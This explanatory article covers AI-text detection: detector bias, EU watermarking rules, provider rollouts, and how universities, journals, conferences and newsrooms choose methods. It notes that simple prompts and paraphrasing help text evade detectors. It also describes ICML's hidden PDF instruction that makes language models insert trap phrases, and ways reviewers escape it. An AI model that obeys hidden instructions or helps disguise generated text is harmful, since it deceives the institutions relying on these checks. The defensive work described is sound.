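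Detectors may also be more likely to flag a student who openly uses a model to correct grammar than one who knows how to disguise generated text. When Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to rewrite its own college application essays in literary language, detection rates fell from as high as 100% to at most 13%. Those were 2023 detectors, but Epoch AI's imitation test shows that a simple prompt can still help text evade detection.

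Thai and colleagues would keep detectors but let each institution decide how much editing to allow. A school could then ignore low scores, which should reduce false accusations. Thai and colleagues have a commercial interest, but the independent Chicago study also found far lower error rates than Liang and colleagues did, though it included no student essays. Teachers would still suspect students if detectors were removed. Adelphi could have judged an essay "too advanced" without software, and a teacher's impression has no measured false positive rate. Chambers and Kelley cite a 2024 survey in which two-thirds of American teachers said they used detectors regularly, so a ban might just lead teachers to use them secretly.

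The two sides disagree most about whether institutions can treat a flag as only a reason to ask questions. Adelphi's handling of Newby's case is evidence that some can't. Even where they can, more innocent second-language writers will face stressful interviews if the detector is biased. A school that wants to keep its detector should first run it on old essays by its own students, compare the false positive rates for second-language writers and other students, and stop using it on second-language writers' work if their rate is much higher.

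## Where each method is used and how to choose one

The methods open to a checker depend first on what the providers do, and in the EU the law now decides much of that.

### What EU law requires of providers

Article 50(2) of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that offer systems for generating text, images, sound or video must ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated", as far as that is technically feasible. According to the European Commission, systems already on the market on 2 August, such as ChatGPT, had until 2 December to comply.

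The Code of Practice, published on 10 June, turns this duty into specific measures. Signing is voluntary and doesn't prove compliance, but the European Commission says it will focus enforcement on whether signatories follow the code. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, and the Commission listed 266 by 18 November. Of these, 103 had signed the part for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Neither xAI, which makes Grok, nor DeepSeek was on the list, although the Act covers any company that offers such a system in the EU.

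For text, the main rules in the Code are these:

- Plain text needs only a watermark, because it can't carry metadata. A Word or PDF file needs signed metadata as well.
- Free-form text longer than 200 tokens must carry the watermark. "Very short text" is exempt, which Freshfields reads as anything under 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words.
- The provider must offer a detector free of charge, though small companies may charge heavy users. It may restrict the detector for text watermarks to verified experts, such as regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, researchers, and educational and civil society organisations.
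- Anyone who runs a check can ask for a signed record of the result, with a hash of the text and the time.

The last rule could matter in an appeal, because a university could show exactly which version of an essay it checked and when.

The European Commission's Code requires providers to demonstrate low error rates but doesn't say how low. Providers must also test their watermarks against paraphrasing and repeated translation, but only as far as is technically feasible. A provider could therefore comply with a watermark that most paraphrases destroy. The restriction on access is meant to last only until more reliable detectors become standard, but the Code sets no date for that.

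It does require signatories to make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027. They must adopt a shared way of sending queries to the right detector, a public signal in the content that identifies the detector to use, a joint detector, or something equivalent. Until then, a newspaper with an anonymous text has to apply to each company separately.

Detectors that look for traces of machine writing in unmarked text remain optional. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that, under the Code, they do not count as mature enough to meet the Act's requirements.

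### Google, Anthropic and OpenAI

The three largest deployments differ in whose text they mark and who can check it. This is the position in December 2026:

| Provider | Text that carries a watermark | Since | Who can check text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini's output | 2024 | No public service |
| Anthropic | Output of supported Claude models, worldwide | August 2026 | Eligible organisations, in a private preview |
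| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex for eligible users in the EU, and API output where the customer opts in | October 2026 | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

Google started first, but its public tools are easy to misunderstand. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) announced a public SynthID portal on 7 October. The portal checks images, video and audio, so it can't check an essay. InfoQ (2026) reports that Google has also released its text watermarking code for anyone to use, but Google's detector wouldn't recognise text that another company had marked with a different key.

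Anthropic's watermark has the widest reach of the three. Anthropic applies it in its apps, Claude Code and its API, and to supported models that customers use through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The company plans to open its detection service to more users over time.

OpenAI chose a narrower rollout. Rijo quotes the company as "not making text watermarking a global default at launch", and its documents don't specify which ChatGPT users or API models are eligible. OpenAI's detector reports whether it finds an OpenAI watermark and reveals nothing about the user or the conversation. The company also plans to open-source the technology.

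The timing of the ChatGPT rollout is less clear than the announcement suggested. In early October OpenAI expected to start within weeks, but in a column on 6 November the consultancy TIMEWELL (2026) could not confirm that the watermark had reached individual users. The legal grace period ended on 2 December. That day, Scott Aaronson told Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, that he was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public still had no effective detection tools.

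How much a missing watermark tells you therefore depends on where the text was generated. ChatGPT should now watermark an essay generated in Lyon if the student's account is eligible, but it normally doesn't watermark one generated in Chicago. Failing to find OpenAI's watermark in a Chicago student's essay is therefore almost no evidence that the student wrote it.

### What users object to

Anthropic's announcement in August drew far more protest than Google's two years of watermarking had. Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, called it unacceptable for a writing tool to "sacrifice an iota of clarity" to embed hidden clues about a text's origin.

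Anthropic replies in *How Claude's text watermarking works* that the method has no practical impact on quality. Its help page makes a slightly stronger claim, that the watermark "doesn't change" quality, but Google's test on Gemini users supports only the weaker one. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that experts also reject the claim that watermarking degrades writing. Gruber's standard is also hard to apply to a language model, because even without a watermark, chance decides between "grey" and "overcast", so there is no original wording for the key to damage.

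Other users worry about being stigmatised. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Business Insider's reporting, dozens of people posted on X that they had cancelled Claude because of the watermark. One of them, Arturo Villarroya, who works in public policy, feared that the watermark would appear in his own writing when Claude had only translated or spell-checked it. He was moving to other tools, including Grok. Anthropic said it had seen no increase in cancellations. The company had 300,000 business customers a year earlier, so a few dozen posts are weak evidence that customers are leaving in large numbers.

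Villarroya's concern has some basis. Stan (2026) points out in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that Claude marks text it has only proofread, which the Act exempts. Anthropic answers that the watermark shows only that Claude processed the text, and can't be traced to a person, organisation or chat. Exempting proofreading would probably be difficult, because the software would have to classify each request as light editing or new writing.

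Stan also notes that a fully machine-written article can appear without a label. A separate rule, Article 50(4), requires publishers to label generated text on matters of public interest, but not if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Such an article may still carry a watermark, but its readers have no way to check for one. Mike Masnick argues more broadly in Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) that the law misses the deceptive content it was meant to catch and burdens legitimate users.

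The strongest practical objection to watermarks is that they push people toward unmarked models. The Australian Computer Society quotes Gartner analysts who expect the new rules to make it harder for people to pass off generated text as their own, but also to increase workers' use of AI tools that their employers haven't approved. Nobody has measured how many people switch to unmarked models, but they are likely to include many of the people a checker most wants to catch.

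### California and China

The United States has no federal watermarking requirement, according to the think tank CEPA, though several states have passed their own laws. California's AI Transparency Act, in force since 2 August 2026, requires providers with more than a million monthly users to put hidden marks in generated images, video and audio and to offer a free public detector for them. The law doesn't cover text, so a Californian university that wants to check essays for watermarks depends on companies choosing to extend the text marking they use in Europe to the United States.

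China's labelling rules, which took effect on 1 September 2025, cover text. They rely mainly on visible notices, which providers must place at the start, at the end or at a suitable point within the text. Providers must also put a hidden label in the metadata of any file. The rules encourage watermarks but don't require them. A user may ask for text without the visible notice, but the provider must then remind the user of their duty to label it and keep a record of the request for at least six months.

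Online platforms in China have to check uploaded files for these labels. They mark content as generated if the metadata confirms it, as possibly generated if the user declares it, and as suspected if they find other traces. The rules forbid malicious removal of labels, but a person who copies two paragraphs into another program loses the metadata and can leave out the notice. The Chinese rules therefore help less than a watermark would when someone has to check pasted text.

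### Universities

Most institutions that check text don't have the watermark key, so they use trained classifiers. Universities usually get them as part of plagiarism software. Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's AI detector in August 2023 after calculating that, even at the 1% false positive rate Turnitin claimed, about 750 of the 75,000 papers it submitted in 2022 would have been wrongly flagged.

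Australian Catholic University kept the same tool for longer, dropping it in March 2025. According to Australia's public broadcaster, the ABC, the university recorded nearly 6,000 misconduct referrals in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, and dismissed roughly a quarter of all referrals after investigation. We can't tell from these figures how many students whose referrals were dismissed had used a model, but a detector can create a lot of investigative work.

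The other methods don't suit universities well. Claude's watermark detector works only for one company's models, and no provider offers a database search. Zero-shot tests are free, but they often misclassify the plain or formulaic prose common in student essays.

### Journals and conferences

Scientific journals often allow authors to use a model if they disclose it, so an editor mainly wants to know whether a disclosure is missing. The American Association for Cancer Research ran the classifier Pangram on tens of thousands of manuscripts and reviews submitted to its journals. *Nature* reported in September 2025 that Pangram found probable machine text in 23% of the abstracts and 5% of the peer reviews from 2024. Fewer than a quarter of the authors had disclosed using a model, although the journals required disclosure.

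A false positive does much less harm at a journal than in a misconduct case, because the journal can respond to a flag by asking the author to disclose any model use. Zero-shot tests would work poorly here, since Nakajima and Mizuno found that these tests missed most abstracts that a model had rewritten. A watermark check would also be of limited use, because many authors are allowed to use a model.

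Conferences have a harder problem with reviewers, who may paste a confidential paper into a chatbot and submit its reply as their review. Pangram screened about 75,800 reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations and classified 21% as fully machine-written.

The organisers of another large meeting, the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), didn't rely on a classifier. They made a kind of watermark of their own:

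1. They compiled a dictionary of about 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper.
2. They hid an instruction in the paper's PDF, invisible to a human reader, telling a language model to include both phrases in any review.
3. They searched the submitted reviews for the phrases assigned to each paper.
4. A person checked every match.

The trap caught 795 reviews (about 1% of the total) written by reviewers who had agreed not to use a model. The organisers rejected 497 papers connected with those reviewers.

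The method doesn't require a key from the model's provider because the organisers control what the model reads. As with a watermark, they can calculate the false positive rate. There are about 14.5 billion possible pairs of phrases. If an honest review contained ten phrases from the dictionary, those would form 45 pairs, and the chance that the assigned pair was among them would be about one in 320 million. The detection rate is much less certain. Reviewers will escape detection if they give the model a typed summary instead of the paper, use a model that ignores hidden instructions or delete the odd phrases, and more of them will know to do so next time.

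### Newsrooms

Editors check articles by freelancers, letters from readers and documents from sources. In 2025 a team led by researchers at the University of Maryland ran Pangram on 186,000 articles from about 1,500 American newspapers. Pangram classified roughly 9% as partly or fully machine-written. The researchers read 100 of the flagged articles, and only five disclosed the use of AI.

That audit was done from outside the newsrooms, and a classifier suited it because the articles came from many unknown models. An editor with a single suspicious submission has better options. The Code gives media organisations and fact-checkers free and unlimited access to signatories' detectors, so a newsroom can add watermark checks to its classifier. An editor can't learn from either check whether the story is true or its author exists, but may be able to settle both questions by phoning the people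 quoted.

### Online platforms

Large platforms handle too many posts for accusations based on a detector alone to be practical. A service with 10 million posts a day and a false positive rate of 0.1% could wrongly flag up to 10,000 human posts daily. Many posts are also too short to test and fall below the Code's 200-token threshold.

Wikipedia's volunteers rely mostly on evidence that anyone can inspect. Since 2025, administrators have been able to delete an article quickly if evidently no person reviewed it and it contains either remarks a chatbot addressed to its user or references that don't exist. In their guide to recognising machine-written prose, the volunteers warn editors not to rely on detectors alone. Only careless users are caught under these rules, but people are rarely punished for an ordinary writing style.

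Researchers have used detectors to estimate how common AI-written text is. In 2024 Creston Brooks and colleagues at Princeton ran GPTZero and Binoculars on new Wikipedia articles, with thresholds set to flag 1% of articles written before ChatGPT. The detectors flagged more than 5% of the English articles created in August 2024.

According to Slaughter and May, the Code doesn't settle whether the provider or the platform is liable if someone strips the marks from generated content and spreads it.

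### Measuring a whole collection

A researcher who wants to know how much of a collection is machine-written doesn't need to decide about any single text. If the error rates are known, a simple formula corrects for false flags and missed texts. With flagged share $r$, false positive rate $f$ and detection rate $d$, the machine-written share is

$$b = \frac{r - f}{d - f}.$$

If $r$ is 5% and $f$ is 1% for Wikipedia, the true share is 5.1% when the detectors catch 80% of machine-written articles and 10.3% when they catch only 40%. The detection rate is usually the least certain of the three numbers, because nobody knows which models the writers used or how much they edited the output.

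Another approach compares word frequencies to estimate how many texts in a collection are machine-written, without identifying which ones. In the earlier weather example, people write "damp" in 30% of reports and the model in 10%. Suppose "damp" appears in 28% of 10,000 new reports. That is a tenth of the way from the human figure to the model's, so about 10% of the reports are machine-written. Allowing only for chance, the range is roughly 6–14%.

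With many words, the researcher looks for the share $\alpha$ that makes the whole collection most probable:

$$\hat\alpha = \arg\max_\alpha \sum_i \ln\big[(1-\alpha)P(x_i) + \alpha Q(x_i)\big]$$

Here $P(x_i)$ is the probability of text $x_i$ under a model of human wording, and $Q(x_i)$ is its probability under a model of machine wording. In 2024, Weixin Liang, who also led the study of TOEFL essays, and colleagues applied this method to peer reviews from four AI conferences held after ChatGPT's release. They estimated that a language model had substantially modified 6.5% to 16.9% of the text, depending on the conference. Reviews for the *Nature* family of journals showed no clear increase over the same period, which makes it less likely that the method was only detecting a general change in English.

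Dmitry Kobak and colleagues estimated language model use without samples of machine-written text. They tracked words in 15 million biomedical abstracts and extrapolated from the years before ChatGPT how often each word should have appeared in 2024. If a group of words appears in 25% of abstracts when earlier trends predict 12%, something new has affected at least 13% of them. They estimated that at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts had passed through a language model. This is a minimum because a model can polish an abstract without adding any of the tracked words. The method will become less reliable as people pick up words that chatbots overuse, such as "delve", because it can't tell whether a person or a model wrote them.

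Frequency methods are usually the better choice for estimating how much of a whole collection was written by language models, and using them doesn't require accusing any individual author. Watermarks would give a more accurate count of text from one provider's models, but they would miss text from other providers' models. A database search would require every provider's logs.

### Five questions for choosing a method

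The order matters, because an early answer can rule out a method before anyone spends time on it.

1. **Whose model is suspected?** If it's one that carries a watermark, start there. If it's unknown, or an open model, plan on a classifier or a zero-shot test.
2. **Who holds the key or the logs?** Find out whether your organisation qualifies for the provider's detector, and apply before you need it. If you control what the writer will give the model, consider making a trap of your own, as the ICML organisers did.
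3. **How long is the text?** Below about 150 words, a provider may not have to mark it and most detectors are unreliable. Either combine several texts by the same writer or don't test.
4. **What would a false accusation cost?** If the result could end someone's studies, use the strictest threshold you can calibrate and treat a flag only as a reason to ask questions. If you only want an overall percentage, tolerate more errors and correct for them.
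5. **Does the writer have a reason to hide?** If so, a negative result means little, so look for evidence outside the wording.

A teacher in Ohio, for example, might have 120 essays to check, each about 1,200 words long. Students who used a language model most likely used ChatGPT, which normally doesn't watermark its text there. The school can apply for Claude's detector, and a match would be valuable, but the detector will miss most cases. The essays are long enough for a classifier, but at a false positive rate of 0.5%, the teacher has up to a 45% chance of wrongly flagging at least one student in a single round. Students who used a model also have a strong reason to disguise it. The sensible plan is to run a classifier only on essays that already look suspicious, then ask those students about their argument and drafts. If the grade has to reflect unaided writing, supervised writing in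 class is better than any detector.

A conference chair with 20,000 reviews doesn't know which models the reviewers used but does control the papers they read, so a hidden instruction like ICML's is the first choice. Even if every honest review contained ten dictionary phrases, the chance of even one false match among all 20,000 would be about one in 16,000. A classifier with a false positive rate of 0.1% could wrongly flag up to 20 reviews. It can still help the chair estimate how many reviews are machine-written and choose which ones a person should read, but the chair shouldn't reject anyone's paper because of it. Many reviews are several hundred words long, so they are rarely too short for detection.

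A regulator checking whether a provider obeys Article 50(2) has the easiest task, because it knows the model and can produce the test texts itself. Signatories to the Code must also give it free access to the detector. The regulator could generate 1,000 answers of more than 200 tokens on several subjects, using ordinary accounts so that the provider can't treat them differently, then run them through the detector along with 1,000 human texts. If the detector finds 80% of the watermarks, the sampling error is about 2.5 percentage points either way. Because fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, the regulator should repeat the test before acting. The Code sets no required detection rate, so the regulator would have to compare the result with the provider's own documented tests and with what competitors achieve.
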